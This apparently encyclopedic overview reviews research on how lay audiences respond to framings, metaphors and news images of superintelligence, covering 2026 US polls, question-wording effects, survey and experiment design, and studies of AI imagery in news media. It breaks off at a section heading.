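# How lay audiences respond to images and framings of superintelligence

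## What a depiction of superintelligence is and how its effect is measured

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that far surpasses the best human minds in nearly every field. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1997) gave an early definition of it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains" in almost all areas, among them social skills, general wisdom and creativity in science. A program that beats everyone at chess but can do nothing else does not qualify. Neither does the scientific community, which can solve problems no single person could but is not itself an intellect. Much of the public argument about superintelligence concerns existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent catastrophe. Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2012) lists extinction as one of four classes of existential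 risk. In the other three, humanity stagnates permanently, reaches its full technological powers in an irreparably flawed form, or reaches them without such flaws but later ruins its prospects. A poll question about extinction therefore covers only part of existential risk.

A superintelligence is hard to picture because nobody has met one and the definition covers only what it could do. Bostrom deliberately leaves open what it is made of (a computer, a network of computers, even cultured brain tissue) and whether it is conscious, so an illustrator or journalist has to supply a body, a voice or a motive. The catastrophe it might cause is no easier to imagine because, as Bostrom notes, even the world wars and the Spanish flu barely show on a graph of world population.

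Lay audiences, meaning people without professional or research experience of AI, picture it by comparing it to things they know. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From tools to thieves*, asked thousands of Americans to complete the sentence "AI is like ...", and the answers included tools, friends, libraries and thieves. Other comparisons come from films. Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues, in *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (2022), list the murderous computer HAL 9000 and Skynet from the *Terminator* films, but also helpful characters such as Data from *Star Trek*. People also compare AI to humans. ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot, dazzled its users with therapist-like conversations, although it only followed simple rules. The "ELIZA effect", which Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans discuss in *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026), is the tendency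 to see mental faculties in even simple computers. *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, objects to both human and mechanical models. The website argues that advanced AI could kill us, but that a dangerous AI would resemble neither a person who hates us nor a runaway lawnmower.

### The parts of a depiction

A depiction is any picture, wording, story or argument that presents the idea of advanced AI to an audience. For example, a poster might show a red-eyed steel robot above the line "It knows what it wants, and it will not ask you." If people who see the poster become more worried, the cause could be the robot, the word "wants", sudden fear, or the memory of a film. To find out, researchers have to change one part and keep the rest the same.

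The picture is the easiest part to change. It can show a robot, a smart speaker or a company logo, or it can be left out. Wording can change without changing the facts, as when "the system thinks" becomes "the system processes data". Attributed mind is what the audience comes to believe about the system, for instance that it sets its own goals or can feel. It overlaps with wording, but a writer can say that a system chooses its own goals even in dry technical prose. Emotion is the fear, hope or curiosity a message arouses. Familiarity depends on the audience as much as on the message, because the same scenario may be new to one reader and familiar from old films to another. An argument gives reasons, such as why a system with the wrong goals would resist being switched off.

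The effects of a depiction's parts are rarely easy to separate. *Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication* (Silva Luna, Bilandzic and Bürger, 2026) reports two German experiments. In one, some participants talked to a chatbot named Kai, which had a human portrait and a warm manner, while others talked to InfoBot, which had a chip icon and a terse, factual style. Name, picture and tone all changed together, so a difference between the groups could not be traced to any one of them. *Framing fast and slow* (Powell, Boomgaarden and colleagues, 2019) shows a way around this problem in research on news about war and refugees. It paired pictures with both matching and clashing texts, which made it possible to estimate the separate contributions of picture and text.

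### Two frames: social progress and Pandora's box

Framing means presenting a subject so that some aspects stand out over others. *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) quotes the sociologists William Gamson and Andre Modigliani, who called a frame "a central organizing idea or story line". The pictures, metaphors and arguments in a message can all share one frame. Framing need not be dishonest. In *Communicating Climate Change*, Nisbet (2009) argues that unframed information does not exist, because anyone who explains a complicated subject has to give some considerations more weight than others.

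Gamson and Modigliani developed their set of frames from the nuclear energy debate, and later researchers extended it to biotechnology and other sciences. Experiments on opinion about AI mostly use two of these frames. In Nisbet and Scheufele's *A Typology of Frames Specific to Science-Related Issues*, "social progress" presents a technology as a way to improve the quality of life or solve problems. "Pandora's box", also called "Frankenstein's monster" or "runaway science", presents it as out of control and possibly catastrophic.

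Bingaman and colleagues ran an experiment that combined pictures with the frames, each written as a single sentence. In the progress version, some say that AI can "make people safer, improve lives, and solve many of the world's problems". In the Pandora's box version, some say that it "brings many dangers, will disrupt lives, and could spell the end of humanity". They chose these frames because both were common in news coverage. Obozintsev, in a University of Delaware thesis, had found them to be the most frequent in a small sample of stories from three newspapers and a cable channel. As examples from 2020, Brewer and colleagues cite a CBS report on doctors and "hi-tech wizards" fighting the coronavirus with AI, and a *New York Times* piece that raised the prospect of a "malevolent artificial intelligence gone amok".

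In practice, the two frames mostly work as "for" and "against", but Nisbet warns against equating a frame with a policy position. For example, Nisbet and Scheufele include in the Pandora's box frame both a call for precaution and fatalism, the view that the path is chosen and action is futile. Of two readers equally alarmed by this frame, one might want strict laws as a precaution and the other might conclude that laws are pointless.

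Framing experiments also differ in what they change. In the classic studies by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, the two versions were logically equivalent, as when a doctor tells one patient that 90 percent survive an operation and another that 10 percent die. Powell and colleagues distinguish this from the emphasis framing found in news, where the versions stress different aspects of an issue. The AI frames are emphasis frames. Some participants may never have heard the claim "could spell the end of humanity," so if their opinions change after reading it, they may be responding partly to new information.

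### What researchers measure

Risk perception is how likely or how serious a person judges a danger to be. Likelihood and seriousness need separate questions, since someone may think extinction would be terrible but will never happen. Policy support is agreement with a measure such as a ban, a licensing rule or public funding for research. Researchers can also ask whether people intend to read more or to talk about the subject with friends. Behaviour is what people then do, such as opening an article, signing a petition or writing to a representative.

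A depiction that affects the first items on that list may not affect the last. Ticking "very worried" takes a second, and a person can be worried without believing that any proposed law would help. Most studies stop at opinions and intentions because a questionnaire can collect them in minutes. Few of the experiments depict superintelligence itself. Most describe chatbots, assistants or AI in general, so their results may not apply to superintelligence.

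### Polls, experiments and before-and-after studies

An opinion poll with a well-drawn sample gives a fair estimate of how common a view is, but it is poor evidence about causes. If viewers of science fiction worry more about AI, the films may have caused the worry, or people who already worry may be drawn to the films. Brewer and colleagues used a panel survey, in which the same people answer questions again months later. This helps to establish which came first, though people still choose their own films and news. Polling on an unfamiliar subject is also difficult because the question may be the first description of superintelligence a respondent has read, which makes the question itself a depiction.

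In a randomised experiment, the researcher randomly assigns people to see different messages. Each group then has a similar mix of young and old, anxious and calm people, and the larger the groups, the closer the match. If the groups' answers later differ by more than chance would produce, the difference must come from the message. One group usually serves as a control. Bingaman and colleagues gave theirs a neutral definition of AI with no frame. Without a control group, a gap between the progress readers and the Pandora's box readers would be ambiguous, because the hopeful text might have raised support, the alarming one might have lowered it, or both.

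A pre/post design questions the same people before and after they see a message. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), a project on how to explain AI to the public, used this design to test several definitions of AI and also ran a survey experiment. In a pre/post design, each participant serves as their own point of comparison, which removes much of the noise. But without a control group, the message's effect can't be separated from the effects of anything else that happens between the two questions. People may think harder the second time, or the first question may have set them thinking. An experiment can also measure people before and after, and the researcher then compares the changes in the two groups.

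Demand effects are a particular worry here, because participants often guess what a study is about and answer as they think the researcher wants. Someone who rates their concern about AI, reads two pages on human extinction and then sees the same question again can easily guess the purpose, and may raise their rating out of politeness. Random assignment does not remove this effect, but if both groups read equally pointed texts, it should shift their ratings in the same direction and largely cancel out in the comparison. It will not cancel out if the control group reads nothing or reads about an unrelated topic such as gardening.

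Researchers can also make a study's purpose harder to guess. Silva Luna and colleagues kept participants unaware of the hypotheses and of the different versions other people were seeing. Measuring behaviour also helps, because politeness is less likely to make a participant spend ten minutes on an article than tick a box.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical study, 400 people rate their worry about superintelligence from 1 (not at all worried) to 5 (extremely worried). Then 200 of them, chosen at random, read text A, in which the system "wants" and "decides". The other 200 read text B, which has the same content but in which the system "computes" and "selects". Everyone then rates their worry again.

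| | Average before | Average after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text A, human-like wording | 3.10 | 3.30 | +0.20 |
| Text B, machine-like wording | 3.05 | 3.20 | +0.15 |

Worry rose by 0.20 among readers of text A, which used human-like wording, and by 0.15 among readers of text B. The effect of the wording is the difference between these changes, 0.05 of a point, which is equivalent to ten of the 200 readers of text A moving one extra step up the scale. Using only the top row would put the effect at 0.20, because it leaves out the rise among readers of text B. Comparing only the final averages would give 0.10, but half of that gap existed before the participants read the texts.

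The 0.05 measures only the effect of wording. Both texts may have raised worry by the same amount, or the rise may be due to demand effects and to participants answering twice. A third group that read a text on another subject would help separate the effect of the content from the effect of answering twice.

Cohen's d is the difference between two group averages divided by the spread of the answers. Spread is usually measured by the standard deviation, which is roughly how far a typical answer lies from the average. Dividing by it lets researchers compare results from a 5-point scale with results from a 7-point scale. If the standard deviation here is 1.0, d for the difference between the changes is 0.05 / 1.0 = 0.05. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. When d is 0.2, a randomly chosen member of the higher group outscores a randomly chosen member of the lower group only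 about 56 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if the groups were alike.

The size of d depends on which difference it measures. In the same data, the before-and-after change for text A alone gives a d of 0.20, four times the d for the effect of the wording. A d from a pre/post study without a control group is therefore not comparable with a d from a randomised experiment.

The observed difference of 0.05 could be a real effect or a result of which people happened to be assigned to each group. If individual changes have a standard deviation of 0.8, chance alone will typically produce a difference of about 0.08 between two groups of 200, so a difference of 0.05 would not be statistically significant. That could mean that the wording has little or no effect, or that the study was too small to detect one.

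A Bayes factor helps to tell these apart. It is the number of times better one hypothesis predicts the data than another. Under "no effect", the observed difference should fall close to zero, with a standard error of 0.08. The rival hypothesis in this example is that true effects are scattered around zero with a standard deviation of 0.4 points. Sampling error widens the spread of observed differences slightly, to √(0.4² + 0.08²), or about 0.41. Each hypothesis gives a bell curve, and the curve's height at the observed difference of 0.05 measures how well the hypothesis predicted it. The heights are about 4.10 for "no effect" and 0.97 for the rival, so the Bayes factor is 4.10 / 0.97, or roughly 4.2. The result is about four times as probable if the wording makes no difference as it is under the rival hypothesis. Many researchers call anything above 3 moderate evidence and anything above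 10 strong.

With only 20 people in each group and the same averages, the Bayes factor would fall to about 1.8, which is close to no evidence either way. The significance test would have found no significant difference in either case. But the Bayes factor also has a weakness, because it depends on how large an effect the rival hypothesis predicts. This matters for an experiment on human-like and machine-like wording that relies on the method. If the rival hypothesis had predicted effects of around 0.1 instead of 0.4, the factor in the study of 400 people would drop from 4.2 to about 1.4. Data can therefore count against a sizeable effect while a very small one remains entirely possible.

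## What people believe and picture before they see a message

People already have opinions about AI, and some picture of what it is, before they see a message about superintelligence. In five US polls from September and October 2026, majorities saw a risk that AI could destroy humanity, worried that it would harm people, thought it was developing too fast or opposed building superintelligence. The size of the majority depended heavily on the question. Although people's opinions are mostly uneasy, most of the pictures they have of AI are quite ordinary.

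### Five polls from autumn 2026

The news organisation Politico commissioned the earliest of the five polls from the polling company Public First, which questioned 2,064 US adults online on 13–15 September. *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (The Express Tribune, 2026) reports that 17 percent considered it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20 percent called the risk significant and 26 percent called it moderate. News reports rounded the total of 63 percent up to two-thirds. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that 22 percent saw a very small risk or none.

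At the time of the poll, by Landymore's account, a researcher had just left the AI company Anthropic and accused it of "gambling with our lives". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had then called on the leading US companies to cooperate on slowing down, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had supported the call. About half of the respondents thought that AI leaders who warn of human extinction believe their own warnings, while 26 percent thought the warnings were marketing.

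In CBS News' poll *Will AI harm humans?* (18 September 2026), most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. They wanted to slow development but not stop it, and were optimistic about scientific advances.

Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll of adults released on 30 September, asked how concerned people were that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Thirty-eight percent were very concerned and 35 percent somewhat concerned, which gives the widely reported 73 percent. Another 25 percent were not so concerned or not concerned at all. Quinnipiac's release mentions recent warnings about "rogue AI agents"; agents are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. But when people had to choose, 52 percent were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33 percent about autonomous agents doing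 so.

In a poll that the Associated Press and the research centre NORC published on 8 October, 64 percent of Americans thought AI was moving too fast, 27 percent thought the speed of development was about right and 8 percent thought it too slow (Fortune, *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast*, 2026). About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. When the poll came out, President Trump had already opposed a slowdown, citing competition with China, and the data centres that power AI had become an issue in the midterm campaigns.

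Only one of the five polls asked about superintelligence by name. The public affairs firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 1,000 registered voters at the end of September, around the time Trump met AI executives at a summit. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 58 percent opposed companies building superintelligent AI, and 61 percent believed humans would keep little or no control over it. The survey described superintelligence to voters as an AI that outdoes people at almost everything, and gave scientific research, strategy and persuasion as examples. Bostrom's definition has general wisdom and social skills in place of strategy and persuasion. Wisdom sounds much safer than those two abilities, which one side can use against another.

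There is little evidence that the news of the preceding weeks caused these results. Only one of the questions had been asked before. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 53 percent expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, about the same as in March, so the general mood was already gloomy half a year earlier. Worry about human survival may still have risen since then, because the repeated question was only about daily life.

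Seventy-four percent of Quinnipiac's respondents also said they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, but about half of Politico's respondents thought those leaders' warnings were sincere. People may find a warning easier to believe than a promise because warning about its own product runs against a company's commercial interest.

Democrats and Republicans differ modestly on extinction risk and more on how fast AI is developing. In the Politico poll, 70 percent of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 saw at least a moderate risk to humanity, compared with 60 percent of Trump voters. About three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast.

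AI is still not a leading political issue, however. In a Gallup poll published days before the election, the economy, healthcare and the Iran war led voters' priorities (Saad, 2026, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*). And while majorities worry about AI's effect on humanity, far fewer people feel personally threatened. In another Gallup poll, 27 percent of workers worried that technology could make their jobs obsolete, up seven points from a year before (Saad, 2026, *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*).

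### How the question shapes the answer

In 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory asked people to name the three most likely causes of human extinction this century, without giving them a list to choose from. About 7 percent of Americans and 11 percent of Dutch respondents mentioned AI. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (2024) reports that 47.9 percent of Americans in the 2023 Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey agreed with the statement "AI is likely to cause human extinction". The two surveys had different samples, but that alone could hardly produce a sevenfold difference between the American figures.

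The most recent estimate of how many people name AI, unprompted, as a likely cause of human extinction appears to come from Great Britain. Between 31 July and 2 August 2024, the research organisation Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 adults there to "list three things" most likely to lead to humanity's extinction in the next 100 years. A language model sorted the answers into categories, and the researchers checked its work by hand. After weighting the sample to match the adult population, they estimated that 9 percent of British adults would name AI or robots, compared with 58 percent for climate change, 42 percent for nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction, 37 percent for pandemics and 25 percent for cosmic events such as asteroids. The survey predates the events of 2026, so the share who would name AI today could be much higher.

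An open-ended question measures what comes to mind first, and one with only three spaces for answers misses anyone who takes AI seriously but ranks it fourth. Rethink Priorities suspects that this limit explains an odd result in its data, where voters for the right-wing party Reform UK tended to be the most likely to mention AI. They were much less likely than others to mention climate change, which may have left them a space for AI.

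A closed list measures which causes people choose when they see them. In 2023 the pollster YouGov showed Britons a list of possible causes of extinction and let them choose up to three. Seventeen percent chose AI or robots, compared with 9 percent in the open survey. YouGov's respondents seem to have picked about two causes each, while nearly everyone in the open survey filled in three. Most causes should therefore score lower on YouGov's list, as climate change, pandemics and asteroids did, but AI scored almost twice as high. Rethink Priorities offers two tentative explanations. Some people may never think of AI as a cause of extinction but find it plausible once somebody suggests it. Others may think of it but worry about looking silly, and feel it is an acceptable answer once they see it on an official list.

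Questions that mention only AI remove the competition from other causes of extinction, and small differences in wording then matter a great deal. Someone who puts the chance of extinction from AI at 5 percent would probably leave AI off a list of three likely causes and would disagree that AI is "likely" to cause extinction. Quinnipiac asked about future systems that "could potentially threaten human survival", and the same person could honestly answer "very concerned" to that question, because a 5 percent chance of everyone dying is alarming and "could potentially" requires only a possibility.

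| What people had to do | Who and when | Share giving AI as a danger | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name three causes of extinction, no list | US, 2023 | 7% | Rethink Priorities |
| Name three causes of extinction, no list | Netherlands, 2023 | 11% | Rethink Priorities |
| Name three causes of extinction, no list | Britain, 2024 | 9% | Rethink Priorities |
| Pick up to three causes from a list | Britain, 2023 | 17% | Rethink Priorities |
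| Agree that AI is likely to cause extinction | US, 2023 | 47.9% | *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* |
| Rate the risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | US, September 2026 | 63% (moderate or higher) | The Express Tribune |
| Rate concern that future AI could potentially threaten survival | US, September 2026 | 73% (somewhat or very) | Quinnipiac University |

Asking people for a probability gives yet another impression. In an earlier US survey by Rethink Priorities, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was about 15 percent, but the most common answer was about 1 percent. A journalist could truthfully report that half of Americans see at least a 15 percent chance of extinction, or that the most common answer is close to zero.

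Poll results also depend on which answers are offered. The Politico poll asked respondents to choose between a statement in favour of pausing development because AI is already "good enough" and one in favour of continuing because of the benefits. Respondents preferred the pause by 48 percent to 31. Quinnipiac offered four options on the pace of development. Only 30 percent chose to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, while 47 percent preferred to slow down. Some of Politico's 48 percent would probably have chosen a slowdown if it had been an option.

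People also agree rather easily with the statements they are shown. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026) reports an October 2025 survey on the use of AI in science and technology, in which 69.5 percent agreed that AI would have harmful unintended outcomes and 51.7 percent agreed that it would have valuable ones. These add up to 121 percent, so at least a fifth of the respondents must have agreed with both. Similarly, 59.4 percent thought AI would "cross boundaries that should not be crossed", and 65.9 percent thought it would let humanity push beyond its current limits. The first idea resembles the Pandora's box frame and the second the social progress frame. Many people evidently hold both, so a message using either frame will often remind its readers of something they already believe.

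None of these formats measures the true level of concern, because people who have rarely thought about the subject may have no settled opinion until they are asked. The open question comes closest to showing what unprepared readers think before they see a message, and the closed ones show how readily those readers will accept the idea once it comes up.

### Whether concern has grown

The rise from 47.9 percent in 2023 to 63 or 73 percent in 2026 does not establish a trend, because the wording of the question also changed. The Sentience Institute's AIMS survey began in 2021 to track US opinion over several years, but its statement about extinction comes from a supplementary survey of 1,099 adults between May and July 2023 and has no earlier counterpart. In that survey, 51.5 percent also said they were concerned about AI ending humanity, in answer to a question taken from YouGov.

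In AIMS, the share of Americans who expected AI to harm future generations rose from 69.2 percent in 2021 to 74.7 percent in 2023. Most already expected this harm in 2021, before ChatGPT was released. The increase of 5.5 points is small for a period in which AI went from a specialist subject to a household product.

*Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) reports the results of the 2024 wave of the AIMS survey. It found that, across the survey's waves, the US public expected superintelligence to arrive within two to five years. It also notes that AIMS leaves people with no opinion out of its agreement figures. This can raise the percentages considerably on a subject as unfamiliar as superintelligence.

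Their main finding is that people's answers differ depending on how researchers recruit them. In November and December 2024 they put the same questions to 1,099 people from panels that closely matched the US census and to 1,510 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. The answers differed on 82 percent of the items. People on Prolific saw AI as less of a threat and were much more used to it. Of these, 64 percent had talked with an AI or robot, compared with 29 percent of the other sample. Differences in age, income, politics and experience with AI did not reliably account for the gap, so researchers cannot simply adjust for it. Many experiments on AI messages use participants from Prolific, as did Rethink Priorities for its open question. These participants may start out calmer and better informed than the public the messages are meant for.

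### Where superintelligence ranks among worries about AI

People who worry about AI may not be worried about superintelligence. In October 2025, the website Clearer Thinking asked 403 Americans to rate 16 possible concerns from 0 (not at all concerned) to 4 (extremely concerned), one at a time and in random order. Travis M. reports in *What's scaring people about AI?* that superintelligence ranked thirteenth, just behind people secretly passing off AI's work as their own and just ahead of low-quality AI content.

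The top three were misinformation, scams and authoritarian control, all things people do with AI. This fits Quinnipiac's finding a year later that more Americans fear human misuse than autonomous agents. Job losses came fourth, and armed drones that choose their own targets came sixth. Gradually handing control to AI came seventh, well above superintelligence, although a writer on existential risk might treat the two as parts of the same problem. A gradual handover may be easier to imagine because software already decides which videos people see.

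Superintelligence ranked thirteenth, but participants were still at least "somewhat concerned" about it on average, a score of 2 or higher. Only the suffering of AI systems, in last place, averaged below 2. The concerns ranked fourth to fifteenth scored close together, and with 403 participants their exact order could easily change in a repeat of the study. It is safer to conclude that superintelligence belongs to a broad middle group and that three kinds of misuse worry people more.

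People who worried about one of the 16 dangers also tended to worry about the other 15, and a single factor accounts for about half of the variation in the answers, according to the technical version, *Study Report* (Travis M.). Someone's answer about superintelligence is thus partly a measure of their general unease about AI. More people were highly concerned about AI's effect on society (55 percent) than about its effect on their own lives (35 percent). Political leaning and self-reported knowledge of AI did not predict overall concern. Women and people who called themselves spiritual were slightly more concerned.

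Clearer Thinking also ran an experiment within the survey. A random half of the participants saw a one-sentence definition of each danger, and the other half also read a longer description with examples. For superintelligence, the longer text described a billion copies of a system smarter than any human, a goal of making as much money as possible, and the end of all life on earth. Average concern was 0.14 points higher among people who read the long descriptions, which was not statistically significant. Travis M. concludes that added detail makes no meaningful difference. The data are consistent with that conclusion, but also with a small real effect, which would be easy to miss with about 200 people in each group. The short definition already mentioned an AI with the power to shape civilisation, so the experiment measured the effect of adding detail to an alarming sentence, not the effect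 of the sentence itself.

### What people picture

Ron Theusch, a truck driver from Minnesota, described two pictures of AI to the Associated Press for its report on its October poll. One was "a train of self-driving trucks 24/7" on the motorway where Theusch works, and the other was the film *Terminator*, "where the robots came back and killed everybody". One interview cannot show how common either picture is. The best source on that is the metaphor study by Cheng and colleagues, which is about AI in general.

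Researchers recruited about 1,000 Americans a month through Prolific between May 2023 and August 2024, with a few months missing, and told them that their "AI is like ..." comparisons did not have to be accurate. The researchers chose this indirect method because people often treat computers as social beings without noticing, so they cannot report it when asked. Removing answers that resembled ChatGPT's left nearly 11,800 metaphors. Software grouped them by meaning, and the team merged the groups by hand until 20 remained.

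The most common comparisons were with a tool such as a calculator (10 percent), a brain (10 percent) and a search engine (9 percent). Assistants and robots (including the Terminator) followed at 8 percent each, and computers at 7 percent. Comparisons closer to superintelligence were rare. Genies and fortune tellers made up 4 percent, living things that might grow beyond human control 2 percent, and gods 1 percent. Thieves, representing stolen art and jobs, made up half a percent. A writer describing an intellect far beyond our own is therefore addressing many people who have a calculator or a search engine in mind.

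To measure human-likeness, Cheng and colleagues used a language model that predicts missing words. They hid the word "AI" in each metaphor and compared the probability that the gap would contain "he" or "she" with the probability that it would contain "it":

score = log [ (P(he) + P(she)) / P(it) ]

Suppose the model gives "he" a probability of 0.3, "she" 0.2 and "it" 0.1 in the sentence "___ is a teacher". The ratio of "he" and "she" combined to "it" is 0.5 / 0.1 = 5. The score is the logarithm of this ratio, which is above zero, so the metaphor counts as human-like. For "___ is a calculator", "it" would be far more probable and the score would be below zero.

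The researchers scored each metaphor's warmth using software that turns text into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for texts with similar meanings. They averaged the numbers for words that people associate with warmth, did the same for cold words, and took the difference as a direction running from cold to warm. A metaphor's warmth is how closely its numbers point in that direction, from −1 to 1. They scored competence the same way.

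The method is crude for single answers, putting "Shoddy thief" on the warm side of the scale and "Like an imaginary friend" on the cold side. Averages over hundreds of metaphors are more trustworthy, and 19 of the 20 groups were warm on average, with thieves as the exception. Even participants who compared AI to an unexplored ocean or jungle mostly wrote about discovery and wonder. These responses are much warmer than those in the 2026 polls. The dates may partly explain the difference, but the task matters too, because asking how AI works encourages people to think of the chatbot they know, while asking about human survival encourages them to think of a threat.

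Over the study period, human-likeness rose by 34 percent and warmth by 41 percent, while competence fell by 8 percent. Comparisons with teachers, friends and assistants became more common, and comparisons with computers and search engines became less common. This may be because people who had talked to a chatbot started to describe the conversation instead of the machine, but the study can't establish the cause. Comparisons with gods also increased, from a very low level. The data end in August 2024, before the incidents with AI agents that worried Americans in 2026, so the drift towards friendlier pictures may not have continued.

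Women and non-binary people used more human-like metaphors for AI than men did. So did people of colour compared with white people, and older people compared with younger people. Older participants and participants of colour also trusted AI more than others did, but women trusted it less than men did, despite their more human-like metaphors. Men more often compared AI to teachers and search engines, and their metaphors portrayed it as warmer and more competent.

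Cheng and colleagues then tested how well the metaphors predicted trust in AI and willingness to use it. Age, gender, ethnicity, use of AI tools and the date of the survey together accounted for 12 percent of the variation in trust. Adding the 20 types of metaphor raised this to about 15 percent, and adding the scores for human-likeness, warmth and competence raised it to 21 percent. All these factors together accounted for 18 percent of the variation in willingness to use AI. Warmth and competence were about as strong predictors of trust as frequency of AI use, and human-likeness was a weaker one. People who compared AI to a thief tended to trust it less, while those who compared it to a brain or a god tended to trust it more.

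About four-fifths of the variation in trust therefore remains unexplained, and it is unclear whether trust in AI leads people to choose friendly metaphors or friendly metaphors encourage trust. Everyone wrote a metaphor before answering the questions about trust, so writing it may also have influenced their answers. And a person can trust a chatbot with a recipe while fearing what future AI systems might do, so these results do not show whether people who picture AI as a friend worry less about extinction than people who picture it as the Terminator.

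## Pictures of AI and whether they change opinions

News editors, publishers and event organisers illustrate AI with a small stock of pictures, commonly white robots, glowing blue brains, columns of falling computer code, and a robot hand reaching for a human one in imitation of Michelangelo's *The Creation of Adam*. *Better Images of AI* (Dihal and Duarte, 2023), a guide for people who choose or create such pictures, argues that these images mislead non-expert readers. The guide draws on four roundtables and four workshops with more than 100 people from technology, the media, education, policy and the arts. Participants could explain what they disliked about the pictures, but the project did not test their effect on audiences.

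### What the critics say pictures do

According to Dihal and Duarte's guide, a picture of a robot above an article misrepresents what AI is, since most AI is software with no body. In their view, a glowing brain misrepresents what AI can do, because it suggests that a machine can match a human brain at everything, and a robot that seems to act by itself hides the people who built the system and should answer for it. They also say that pictures of robots deep in thought, or working on difficult maths at a blackboard, feed "unrealistic fears and expectations" that superintelligence will arrive imminently. They wrote this in early 2023. AI systems now solve difficult maths problems, so the blackboard in such a picture is now less misleading than the robot's body.

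Maggie Mustaklem, a doctoral researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, makes a similar case in the Reuters Institute interview *What's wrong with the robots?* Mustaklem points out that nobody would put a photo of a pear above an article about apples, but editors put robots above articles about large language models, the text-producing systems behind chatbots. Mustaklem says this happens because stock photo libraries offer little else and because the person who writes an article in a newsroom rarely chooses its picture.

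In *More than humanoid robots and cyborgs?*, Leidecker-Sandmann, Lüders and colleagues quote Alberto Romele, who calls some stock pictures of AI "unethical" because they show more than researchers have achieved. Romele also calls them "unpolitical" because they reduce any disagreement about AI to simple oppositions, such as good against bad or humans against machines.

These critics assume that people often see misleading pictures of AI and that the pictures change what they think. Researchers can test the first assumption with a content analysis, which counts what appears in a large sample, but they need an experiment to test the second. The experiment has to measure more than one kind of opinion, because the critics expect several different effects. They expect androids with guns to make people more afraid of AI, and glowing brains to make people overrate it. Dihal and Duarte say the colour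 blue nudges people towards acceptance and resignation. A survey that only measured support for AI could miss all of these effects if they cancelled each other out. It would also miss any change in whom people hold responsible when AI goes wrong.

### What newspapers and websites print

In *The robot or the brain?*, Lock outlines a project to classify news pictures of AI automatically and notes that there was only anecdotal evidence at the time that robots and brains dominate them. Leidecker-Sandmann and colleagues have since collected 818 pictures from 589 articles with AI in the headline or subtitle, published in six national newspapers and news magazines in Germany. Of these, 150 appeared in 2019 and 668 in the year from November 2022, the month ChatGPT came out. Three coders recorded the objects in each picture.

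People were by far the most common object, making up 44 percent of objects in 2019 and 45 percent in 2022/23. Robots fell from 16 percent to 7 percent, while computers rose from 9 percent to 13 percent. A picture can contain several objects, so the share of pictures with a robot is a little higher. The coders found 67 robots in the 668 pictures from 2022/23, so at most about one picture in ten showed one.

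This share is much smaller than the critics suggest, but most of the people in these pictures are the scientists, managers or artists an article is about, and their portraits do not try to show AI. Objects that represented AI directly made up 37 percent of the total in 2019 and 23 percent in 2022/23. Robots accounted for roughly 43 percent of these objects in 2019 and 30 percent in the later period, when almost all of them were humanoid. German picture editors who wanted to show AI itself therefore still chose a humanoid robot fairly often.

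The coders also compared the pictures with the kind of AI each article described, and Leidecker-Sandmann and colleagues conclude that there was no marked mismatch. Only 8 percent of the articles on generative AI, which produces text or images, came with a robot in 2022/23, so the mismatch that Mustaklem compares to a picture of a pear above an article about apples was uncommon in these publications. The conclusion seems generous in other cases. Robots most often accompanied articles about reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. The researchers consider this a reasonable match because engineers use the method in robotics, but engineers also use it to train chatbots and game-playing programs, which have no bodies. A portrait of a manager also could not count as a mismatch, whatever the article was about.

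In *The thousand faces of images in AI news*, Zhai, Guo and colleagues (2025) studied pictures from AItopics, a website that collects news about AI. A neural network trained to recognise objects turned each picture into a list of numbers, and a second program sorted pictures with similar numbers into ten groups. The researchers looked through the groups and found three visual frames. Some pictures make AI look lifelike or concrete, which brings it closer to the reader. Others show humans and machines as friends or rivals. The rest are sensational, with strong colours and symbols.

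Pictures of robots were the most common type in this collection, and their share grew between 2015 and 2019, according to Leidecker-Sandmann and colleagues. The two studies may disagree because they looked at different publications. Large newspapers can send a photographer to meet the scientist, whereas many websites depend on the stock libraries that Mustaklem complains about. In an unpublished conference paper by Kong, which the German team also summarises, people appeared in 72 percent of the *New York Times*'s pictures of AI and 85 percent of *China Daily*'s, which fits this explanation. Counting methods may matter too, because the software put a photo of a person beside a robot into a single group, while the German coders recorded both.

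The critics' claim about how common these pictures are therefore holds better for stock libraries and parts of the web than for leading newspapers. Neither study tested how readers respond to the pictures. Zhai and colleagues speculate that lifelike pictures "may shorten the psychological distance" between readers and AI. Leidecker-Sandmann and colleagues say in a footnote to an earlier version of their paper that a content analysis cannot show effects.

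### Sixteen combinations of picture and text

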